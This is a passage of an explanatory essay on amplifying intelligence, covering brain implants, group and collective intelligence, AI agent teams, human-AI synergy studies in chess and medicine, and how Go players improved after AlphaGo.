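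Adding processing capacity to the brain is still at the patent stage. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design patented in November 2026 in which neurons grown outside the body lie on the surface of the cortex and grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would stimulate them. Living connections might reach far more of the brain than wires can, with less damage. But the patent uses the new cells as an interface, and a brain would still have to learn to use them for reasoning.

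Engineers would also need to know how the brain represents what they want to add. Yudkowsky and Soares call this decoding the "data format" of thought, and believe scientists are far from doing it. Jiang argues that some abilities cannot be copied as a single file. A pianist's skill depends on the size of the hands, the feel of the keys and years of correcting mistakes, so reproducing a pianist's brain activity in another person would not make that person a pianist. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract concepts would be easier to write into the brain. This is a gap in the case against implants, because facts and concepts would matter more for reasoning than piano playing does.

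Speed would limit even a working implant. Added neurons would be no faster than the ones people already have. An added chip could be as fast as any computer, but the same chip could run without a brain attached. If the chip solved a problem, its owner could either check the reasoning at roughly reading speed or accept the answer on trust, as chatbot users can already do without surgery.

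## Groups, institutions and culture as sources of intelligence

Working in groups has increased what people can do far more than drugs or implants, which act on one brain at a time. People today can sequence a genome or land a probe on Mars with much the same brains as the people who invented writing about 5,000 years ago. The gain came from shared knowledge, specialised work and institutions that catch mistakes. But AI systems can also work in groups, and they avoid some of the delays that hold human groups back.

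### Voting and averaging

A group can be more accurate than its individual members if it decides by majority vote. The French mathematician Condorcet proved the first "jury theorem" in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and one voter's mistakes are unrelated to another's. As the group grows, the accuracy of a majority vote then rises towards 100 per cent.

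If three voters are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). With eleven such voters, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101, about 98 per cent. The effect reverses when voters are usually wrong. If each of the eleven were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right only about 25 per cent of the time.

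Real voters' mistakes are usually related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that even voters who never talk to each other may have heard the same lying witness or sat in the same hot courtroom. Suppose the evidence is sound in 80 per cent of trials, and each juror is then right 70 per cent of the time. In the other trials the evidence is misleading, and each juror is right only 20 per cent of the time. Each juror is therefore right 60 per cent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). But even a jury of a million would get nearly all the misleading cases wrong, so its accuracy would not exceed 80 per cent.

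For numerical guesses, averaging does the work of voting. The gain follows from an identity, which the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average squared individual error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance between the guesses and their mean. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 80, 110 and 140. Their mean is 110, so the crowd's squared error is 10² = 100. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700, and the diversity is (900 + 0 + 900) ÷ 3 = 600. The identity holds, since 700 − 600 = 100. Diversity can't be negative, so by this measure a crowd is never worse than its average member.

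*The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* warns that a more diverse crowd is not necessarily more accurate, because individual error may rise along with diversity. If the first person had guessed 20 instead of 80, diversity would rise from 600 to 2,600, but the average individual error would rise from 700 to 2,700, leaving the crowd as far from the truth as before.

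Discussion can also reduce diversity without improving accuracy. In an experiment with 144 people, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) found that even mild social influence could have this effect. Other researchers have found that exchanging estimates helps, and *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the results as conflicting. Discussion probably helps when the better-informed people are also more persuasive.

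### Whether groups have a general intelligence

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups that work together, rather than just voting or averaging their answers, have something like g, the general factor behind individual test scores. They studied 699 people in groups of two to five across two experiments. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip.

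Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores in the first experiment and 44 per cent in the second, which had 152 groups. Both figures are typical of individual intelligence tests. Woolley and colleagues called the factor c, for collective intelligence. Each group in the first experiment also played draughts against a computer. Its result correlated at 0.52 with its c score but at only 0.18 with its members' average intelligence.

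The strongest predictor of c was how evenly people took turns to speak. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (a correlation of −0.41). Groups scored higher when their members did better on average at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). They also scored higher when they had a larger proportion of women (0.23), largely because women did better on the eyes test. Members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.15 with c, and group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict it.

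Woolley and colleagues suggested that raising a group's intelligence might be much easier than raising a person's. That would be good news for intelligence amplification, but their evidence is only correlational. A capable group might share speaking time more evenly because more of its members have something useful to say.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and found that c explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that scores on different tasks rose and fell together partly because a few groups made no effort and so did badly at everything. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation.

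Bates and Gupta raised a different objection in 2017, after three studies with 312 people. They found that members' IQs accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group scores, and that neither turn-taking nor the number of women made groups do better. On this view, c mostly reflects the g of a group's members.

*g versus c*, a review of 19 samples, found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the c factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. On average, c had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on tasks outside the test, compared with 0.06 for members' average IQ. But three earlier meta-analyses had put the figure for average IQ at 0.28, and about four-fifths of the samples in the review were too small to detect correlations of this size reliably.

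Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How a group worked together was the strongest predictor of this factor, ahead of members' skill. But Woolley was one of the researchers, so the result does not explain why independent teams struggled to find the factor. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, returned to the same 22 studies and divided the factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning. *High-performing teams* found no significant link between group scores and turn-taking, skill at reading emotions or the proportion of women, though conscientious members did seem to help.

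Some groups are probably better than others at a range of tasks, but the evidence that this ability is separate from their members' own abilities is weak. Even if c, the proposed factor for general group ability, is real, it only ranks groups against one another, as IQ ranks people, and does not measure how much more a group can solve than a person can.

### Cumulative culture

Laboratory groups last a few hours and have to solve everything themselves. Outside the laboratory, people start from what earlier generations worked out. This build-up of knowledge is called cumulative culture, and it is why millions of students can learn calculus in a year or two, though hardly any of them could have invented it.

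In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that the rate of innovation depends heavily on how many people are in contact with one another, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much their ideas and practices vary. Small differences in accuracy matter a lot. Suppose a technique has ten steps and each learner copies each step correctly 95 per cent of the time. After five generations, the chance that the whole technique has survived is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If writing raises the accuracy of each step to 99 per cent, the chance is about 60 per cent.

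Division of labour lets a society hold more knowledge than any one person could learn. In 1776 Adam Smith described a workshop where ten people, each doing one or two steps of pin-making, produced about 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought that an untrained person working alone could not have made 20. Markets connect specialists who never meet. In a 1945 example from the economist Friedrich Hayek, tin becomes scarce and its price rises, so manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. Science adds a way to discard mistakes, because researchers publish their methods and rivals look for faults. In *What makes us smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) credit scientific, legal and political institutions with making crowds wiser.

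This history is the strongest precedent for the idea that people will develop along with their machines. The Royal Society's *Evolution of collective intelligence* (2026) discusses the possibility that groups came to think better by gradually building up shared material and cultural aids. Muthukrishna and Henrich suggest that the same process helps explain the Flynn effect. If so, people became better at the kinds of thinking that their new tools and institutions required.

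Libraries and prices, like Otto's notebook, do nothing without people, but an AI system can read the books and decide what to buy. As AI systems get better at this, the history of writing and printing becomes a less reliable guide to what will happen to people.

### Why progress takes more and more people

Larger societies tend to have more complex technology, but the benefit of size shrinks as they grow. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, cultural complexity usually rises with the logarithm of population. Growing from 10,000 people to 100,000 therefore adds only about as much complexity as growing from 1,000 to 10,000. Music and language do not clearly evolve faster in larger populations, and large groups are sometimes less innovative than small ones.

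One reason is that larger teams are harder to coordinate. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other, which is 10 pairs for a team of five and 1,225 for a team of 50. Managers and departments reduce the number of conversations, but then some people never hear what they need to know. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* treats diversity as both the most promising source of innovation and the hardest to use, since people with very different assumptions find it harder to work together.

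Research shows the same diminishing returns. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth by how much more the American economy produced from the same labour and capital. It estimates the number of researchers by how many the country's research spending could have hired. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so growth is 23 ÷ 41, or a little over half, of its earlier rate. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity has declined similarly in work on crop yields, cancer and heart disease.

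These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion, although the second step adds a million times as many. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Still, people have come to expect steady percentage growth, and research productivity has been falling by about 5 per cent a year. At that rate, a country would need to double its research effort every 13 or 14 years to keep growth constant, which no country can do indefinitely with people alone.

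Part of the problem may be the time it takes to learn. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Ben Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams. Cumulative culture makes people more capable, but it also gives each new researcher more to learn before adding to it, which slows the next advance.

### Groups of AI agents

AI systems avoid much of this delay. Once a company has trained a model, it can start thousands of copies, each with everything the model learned in training. The copies can exchange long documents in seconds. AI systems have a clear advantage in two of Muthukrishna and Henrich's three conditions, contact and accurate copying, but are weak in the third, variety.

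In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent split a question among other agents, all versions of its Claude model. The system scored 90 per cent higher than a single agent on the company's internal test. But it processed roughly four times as much text as a single agent typically does, so some of the gain may have come from extra computing rather than from collaboration.

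In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) compared teams of AI agents with single agents given equal computing budgets. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. At financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent. At a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Ashby's method of searching for solutions also required a problem that could be broken into separate parts. The models are now about a year out of date, so the percentages will have changed, but AI teams clearly lose effort to coordination too.

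Lack of variety is a particular problem for groups of AI models. If eleven copies of a model always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is no better than one copy's answer. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

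Copying can make a group's judgment worse. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, simulated a population of forecasters who each looked at only a few of the relevant facts. When they could copy more successful forecasters, individuals became more accurate but their majority vote became less accurate, because too many of them looked at the same facts. The most accurate crowds came from forecasters who learned alone and earned more for being right when others were wrong. The forecasters were simple programs, so the result is only suggestive, but AI developers are also tempted to copy whatever works best.

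Variety matters less when a computer can check the answer. If each attempt at a mathematical proof independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts have a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof. A majority vote would be useless here, but a proof-checking program can pick out the correct proof. Shared errors should therefore hold AI groups back most on questions that nobody can check quickly, such as whether a new welfare policy will work. Developers can also give agents different information or reward them for disagreeing, so this weakness looks more like an engineering problem than a permanent human advantage.

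### What human groups would still contribute

People who expect human institutions to keep an advantage over AI often point to the variety of human experience. A night nurse or a hill farmer knows things that nobody has written down, and an AI system trained mostly on text will not know them.

A model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers shows why such first-hand knowledge matters. Suppose that knowing the best way to farm is worth 10, and that working it out takes effort equal to 2, for a net gain of 8. Copying a neighbour takes no effort, but the neighbour's method may be out of date because conditions keep changing. While copiers are rare, they gain more than 8, so more people start copying. They then increasingly copy other copiers, whose methods are older, until copying is also worth only 8. The population ends up no better off than if nobody copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox. *Revisiting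 Rogers' Paradox in the context of human-AI interaction* (2026) extends the model to people who learn from AI systems that are also learning from people.

People who investigate the world for themselves would therefore stay useful even if AI systems were better at reasoning. But this advantage could shrink, because AI systems can also collect new information through sensors, interviews and experiments. It could also shrink if everyone asks the same few systems for advice, because people's views may become more alike, as their estimates did when they saw one another's answers.

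AI can also help human groups deliberate. Tessler and colleagues (2024) had an AI system use the opinions of people in British discussion groups to draft statements that all members of a group might accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

Human groups can also contribute goals and legitimacy, neither of which depends on being the better problem-solver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes whether a procedure gets the right answer from whether it respects people's right to take part. Jury theorems address only the first question. Citizens could insist on human juries and elected parliaments even if machines made fewer mistakes, and they could keep the power to choose what the machines work on. That would preserve human authority without making human groups any better at solving problems.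 The authority could become a formality if officials got used to approving recommendations they had no practical way to check.

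## What people and AI achieve together

A person with an AI system usually does better than the same person alone, which researchers call augmentation. Synergy, which is rarer, means that the pair does better than either one alone. Without synergy, when the AI is the stronger partner, it would do better without the person. In experiments from 2020 to 2023, people and AI achieved augmentation on average but not synergy. They fell furthest short of synergy when the AI was the stronger partner, and something similar had already happened in chess.

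### Chess teams

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov tried the kind of team Vinge had proposed in 1993, in a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, where each player could consult a computer. They drew 3–3. Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments admitted people, programs and teams of both, known as centaurs. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that a centaur won every tournament, although programs could already beat any human player. One winning entry used the Hydra chess computer, and it is unclear how much a person added. Two amateurs who knew chess software well won the first tournament, which surprised people who had expected a grandmaster to win.

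When programs recommended different moves, the human partner often decided which one to trust in that position, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). People could also see some things too far ahead for the programs to detect. Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, gives an example from correspondence chess, in which players may take days over a move and use any software they like. Engines of the time recommended castling for White, because this kept White a pawn ahead. But the extra pawn was worthless, since Black could block the position and draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, and won.

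Edwards says that engines based on neural networks have almost ended such opportunities. He won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) explains that one opponent lost through an apparent clerical error and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The other 120 games in the final produced one ordinary win. The 33rd final had no ordinary wins. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten caused by the death of one of the players. Ten people shared the title. The 2026 edition of the report shows that the 34th final was 54 per cent complete by August 2026 and that every finished game was a draw.

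These results suggest that when everyone has a strong engine, no player adds enough to beat the others. Part of the reason may be that good chess on both sides probably leads to a draw, so a human could contribute a little without ever changing a result. The results don't compare a centaur with an engine playing alone. A 2017 freestyle tournament, where an engine came first and the best centaur third, gives slightly more direct evidence. By 2024, Marginal Revolution reported, a program was even doing the human's job of choosing which engine to follow.

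A chess simulation by Shoresh and Loewenstein helps explain how a weaker partner can have something to offer and still not help. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong human amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves.

When the partners were of similar strength, the team could outscore either one alone. Against a standard opponent, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone scored 0.35, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored up to 0.50. It scored 0.54 with a manager that had never been taught chess and had learned only which partner to trust in which positions. With a manager that could look ahead by simulating both partners and the opponent, the team scored 0.80, so the other managers missed most of the possible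 gain.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then made Leela much stronger. Maia, the weaker partner, still sometimes had a better move, and the simulating manager could improve on Leela by occasionally choosing it. The realistic managers could not improve on Leela because they had difficulty telling which of Maia's moves were better.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the same thing outside chess. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks such as diagnosing disease or spotting fake reviews. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, the same unit as in the drug trials.

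| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better partner, all tasks | −0.23 |
| Pair against the better partner, when the person was better | +0.46 |
| Pair against the better partner, when the AI was better | −0.54 |
| Pair against the better partner, deciding between options | −0.27 |
| Pair against the better partner, creating something | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

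One of the experiments shows the effect of relative strength especially clearly, because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people 55 per cent. Together they scored 69 per cent, worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time and people 81 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer.

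If that is right, better AI makes synergy harder to achieve. A task moves from the +0.46 row of the table to the −0.54 row when the AI overtakes the person. The better AI still helps people more, but they would get better results by leaving the task to it. For work that the law or ethics reserves for people, however, the relevant comparison is with a person working alone, and people do better with AI than without it.

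Creative tasks may have gone better because they are easier to divide between a person and an AI. Someone who wants a picture can supply the idea and let the AI fill in the details, whereas in most of the decision tasks both partners answered the whole question and the person then chose. The evidence is thin, as only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks. The difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not.

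Results also varied greatly between experiments, and the averages describe systems that are now at least three years old. Many were simple classifiers that gave a label and perhaps a confidence level. Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that neither partner could attempt alone, and working together may help most on those. Picking the better partner after seeing the results also biases the comparison slightly against the pair, because that partner will sometimes have done better by luck.

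Another possible objection is that the participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback. Pairs that received it did slightly better than the stronger partner alone (+0.12), and pairs without it did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

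Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the effect was −0.31; with both, it was +0.30, though the second figure is very uncertain. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and people presumably need to see some failures before they can tell good explanations from bad ones. But none of the studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so something else about the ten papers could be responsible. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had question-by-question data, people learned to follow a better AI when they had useful information about it. That would bring a pair up towards the AI's level, but to exceed it, people also have to learn when not to follow the AI.

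### How selective a person has to be

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The person is right and the AI is wrong in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7 per cent of cases, which the person could fix. The person is wrong and the AI is right in 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 per cent of cases, which the person could spoil. They agree in all other cases.

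Someone who overrode the AI at every disagreement would fix the 7 per cent, spoil the 27 per cent and end up back at 70 per cent accuracy. The pair beats the AI only if

7 × (share of fixable cases overridden) > 27 × (share of spoilable cases overridden).

The person must therefore be about four times as likely to override the AI when it is wrong as when it is right (27 ÷ 7 = 3.9). If the AI is 99 per cent accurate, the person could fix 0.7 per cent of cases and spoil 29.7 per cent, so the ratio must be about 42.

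A person whose judgement is good enough to improve one AI's results can worsen those of a more accurate AI. Suppose a person overrides the AI in 60 per cent of the cases where doing so would fix an error and 10 per cent of the cases where it would introduce one, a ratio of six to one. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, the person fixes errors in 4.2 per cent of all cases and introduces them in 2.7 per cent, which raises accuracy to 91.5 per cent. With an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, the person fixes errors in 0.4 per cent of cases and introduces them in 3.0 per cent, so accuracy falls from 99 to about 96.4 per cent.

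The condition is easier for a more skilled person to meet. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time needs a ratio of 11 with the 99 per cent AI. The required ratio is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's, which here is 99 ÷ 9. But there is less to gain from overriding a stronger AI. Perfect overriding would add 7 percentage points to the weaker AI's accuracy in the first example and only 0.7 to the stronger one's.

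This arithmetic counts all mistakes equally, but some are often worse than others. A doctor who orders several unnecessary follow-up scans to catch one missed cancer may be doing the right thing, even if the number of correct answers goes down.

### The dominance trap

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this condition that does not assume that the human's and the AI's mistakes are unrelated. If the AI is more accurate than the human, and the final answer always matches theirs when they agree, the pair achieves synergy exactly when good overrides outnumber bad ones.

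They applied the idea to seven medical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. The last two columns count the cases in which clinicians kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Kept own answer, rightly | Kept own answer, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
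| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

In the first four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who did better with it than without it but worse than the AI alone. In the other three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, and the two together were more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in a different set of studies.

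Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can make people too reliant on it to correct its mistakes. Their own counts suggest instead that clinicians trusted the AI too little. In the knee study, when the clinician was wrong and the AI was right, clinicians kept their wrong answer in 238 of 284 cases, or 84 per cent. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 cases, or 91 per cent. They were only 1.08 times as likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong as when it was right, and they needed a ratio of 1.27 to match the AI alone. In the other three failures, too, clinicians kept most of the wrong answers that the AI could have corrected.

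Making clinicians commit to a diagnosis first may have encouraged this, and people who see the AI's answer first may well make the reverse mistake. Five of the seven studies also simulated the AI, so the clinicians could not draw on experience with the tool. Both studies with a real AI tool achieved synergy, but two studies are too few to show that using a real tool was the reason.

### When both make the same mistakes

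A person can correct only those AI mistakes that they wouldn't make themselves. In the earlier example, if the person were also wrong in every case the AI got wrong, the share of fixable cases would fall from 7 per cent to zero.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to calculate how correlated two partners' mistakes can be before combining their answers stops helping. Once the correlation reaches a threshold, no rule based on the partners' answers and confidence levels can beat the better partner. For equally accurate partners, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy, so two partners who are each right 55 per cent of the time would need a correlation below about 0.55 to do better together than alone.

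This simple threshold is exact only when the partners' accuracy is near chance, which is 50 per cent for a yes-or-no question. For more accurate partners, the threshold also depends on how well their confidence tracks whether they are right. Guo and colleagues illustrate the simple version with partners who are 75 or 80 per cent accurate, but it cannot be taken literally at those levels. It would imply that more accurate partners can share more of their mistakes and still achieve synergy, whereas Guo and colleagues conclude that accuracy makes synergy harder. Their more useful finding is that a partner who is less confident when likely to be wrong can contribute more than one who is always equally confident.

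Human forecasters and AI seem to share many mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. On questions about future events, the correlation between their errors was 0.96. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. On predictions of the results of social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22.

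Byun and Wilder considered people who do not know how accurate the AI is, as often happens with a new model or a new kind of question. They can be sure of gaining from the AI's forecast if it is at least somewhat informative and its errors are unrelated to theirs or tend to go the other way. If the errors tend to go the same way, they can be sure of gaining only when their own forecasts are poor enough and the AI's good enough, which is closer to replacing the person than to helping. Asking the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation between its errors and people's on both sets of questions, but made it negative only for the social science experiments. For those, the combined forecast was still only slightly better than the human one.

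There is also no general method for reliably combining two opinions. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied partners who each give a well-calibrated probability, meaning that things they call 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time. They showed that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it nearly always follows the same partner. They also found an arrangement guaranteed to avoid this problem, in which one partner makes the decisions and the other steps in only for obvious errors.

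### Conversation instead of advice

All these limits apply to partners who each produce an answer and then choose one. People who use chatbots can also ask questions, supply a missing step or point out a mistake, and may reach an answer that neither the person nor the chatbot would have given alone.

The best evidence on what people and AI achieve together comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed data from 667 people. They answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two AI models. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o alone and 39 per cent for Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and the pairs did better than GPT-4o alone. Working with Llama raised it by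 about 16 points, even though Llama alone was less accurate than the average person.

People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received the AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, that group did worse than people working alone.

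Skill at answering the questions alone was related to, but separate from, skill at working with the AI. People who were better at working out what information the AI had got more from it, but were no better at solving problems alone. Skill at using AI may therefore be worth teaching separately.

This is evidence against the idea that a person can add nothing to a stronger AI, since GPT-4o was clearly stronger than the average participant. But the comparison may favor the pairs, because in a conversation the model gets several attempts and someone to prompt it again. A fairer comparison might let the same model check its own work. Both models also date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger. Even an excellent human partner can add little on questions that an AI almost always gets right.

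### When the AI works alone for hours

In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision on each question. AI agents now often work on a task for hours and return a finished program or report, after making thousands of small decisions that nobody reviewed. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that people should move to specifying the work, checking it and overseeing the systems that do it. They find support for this shift in experiments but very little sign of it yet in jobs data.

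Researchers have hardly tested giving people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis did this. Their average result was positive (+0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be chance.

Setting goals is the human contribution least exposed to the override problem. An architect's client who wants a larger kitchen and a smaller garden is stating a preference, not a prediction that a better forecaster could correct. The client may still be wrong about what they will enjoy, and an AI that knows them well might guess better. Choosing goals also takes little time, and one person's goals can keep many AI agents busy.

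People can also supply facts that the AI lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example from the 1950s, a formula predicts from someone's habits that they will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that they have just broken a leg. The friend is right to ignore the formula, even without being better at prediction in general. With a modern AI system, the friend can mention the broken leg. The system then has the same information, so there is no further reason to override it. The friend is still useful as a source of first-hand knowledge.

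Human checking helps most when the AI is fairly reliable but not very reliable. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. If a person checks only at the end and sends faulty work back to the start, the agent will need about 273 steps on average. If the person checks every 25 steps, always spots a mistake and sends back only the faulty 25, it will need about 129. But if the agent gets 99.99 per cent of steps right, it will need about 101 steps without the extra checks and 100 with them, so the extra checks mostly waste the person's time.

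A person also has to be able to spot the mistakes. In the safe arrangement that Peng and colleagues identified, one partner catches the other's obvious errors. This suits a manager who notices that a budget has the wrong currency or that a report leaves out the main customer. It works much less well when the errors are subtle or the work is beyond what the manager could have done. Automatic tests and other AI systems can do some of the checking, as a program took over from the human referee in chess. People may also lose the skill to check work that they no longer do themselves.

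Time also limits human review. If an agent produces in an hour what would take a person a week, and a thorough review takes a day, the reviewer will soon fall behind. The company can then slow the agent down, check only a sample of its work, or let the reviewer skim and approve everything, which would make the approval a formality.

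## What using AI does to people's own skills

Using AI can make people better or worse at working without it. Professional Go players improved after they started studying with programs stronger than themselves. School students who could get answers from a chatbot, however, did worse in a later exam than classmates who had practised alone. The outcome seems to depend mainly on whether the person still does the thinking, but most of the experiments were short, and the longer studies have conflicting results.

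People miss useful practice when they hand an AI system the tedious parts of a task, such as recalling a half-forgotten rule or hunting for their own mistake. Oakley and colleagues made the same argument about falling IQ scores. But an AI system can also do some of what a good teacher does, such as explaining a step, pointing out an error at once, or showing the learner an approach that nobody had thought of. Work done with the tool looks much the same whether the person is learning or missing practice, so researchers have to test what the person can do without it.

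### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. Other very strong programs had appeared by the end of 2017, and professionals began to study with them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. A later program, KataGo, estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move KataGo preferred. Each move's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gave a 52 per cent chance when KataGo's choice gave 55 per cent scored 97.

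Scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points. Over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60, this would add roughly 18 percentage points to the chance of beating an opponent who had not improved. Novel moves, which created a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game, improved by 1.1 points. They had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves before 2016 and were almost as good afterwards.

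The players seem to have learned something general rather than just memorising what the programs did. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement in the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by then nearly every game has reached a position the player has never seen. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in training could have contributed. Still, AI is the most likely cause, because the improvement came suddenly after decades of little progress.

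Chess computers seem to have helped less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites research in which training with them raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. A player can expect to score about 51.6 per cent against an opponent rated 11 points lower. Lower-rated players gained most, and those at world-championship level did not gain.

### AI tutors

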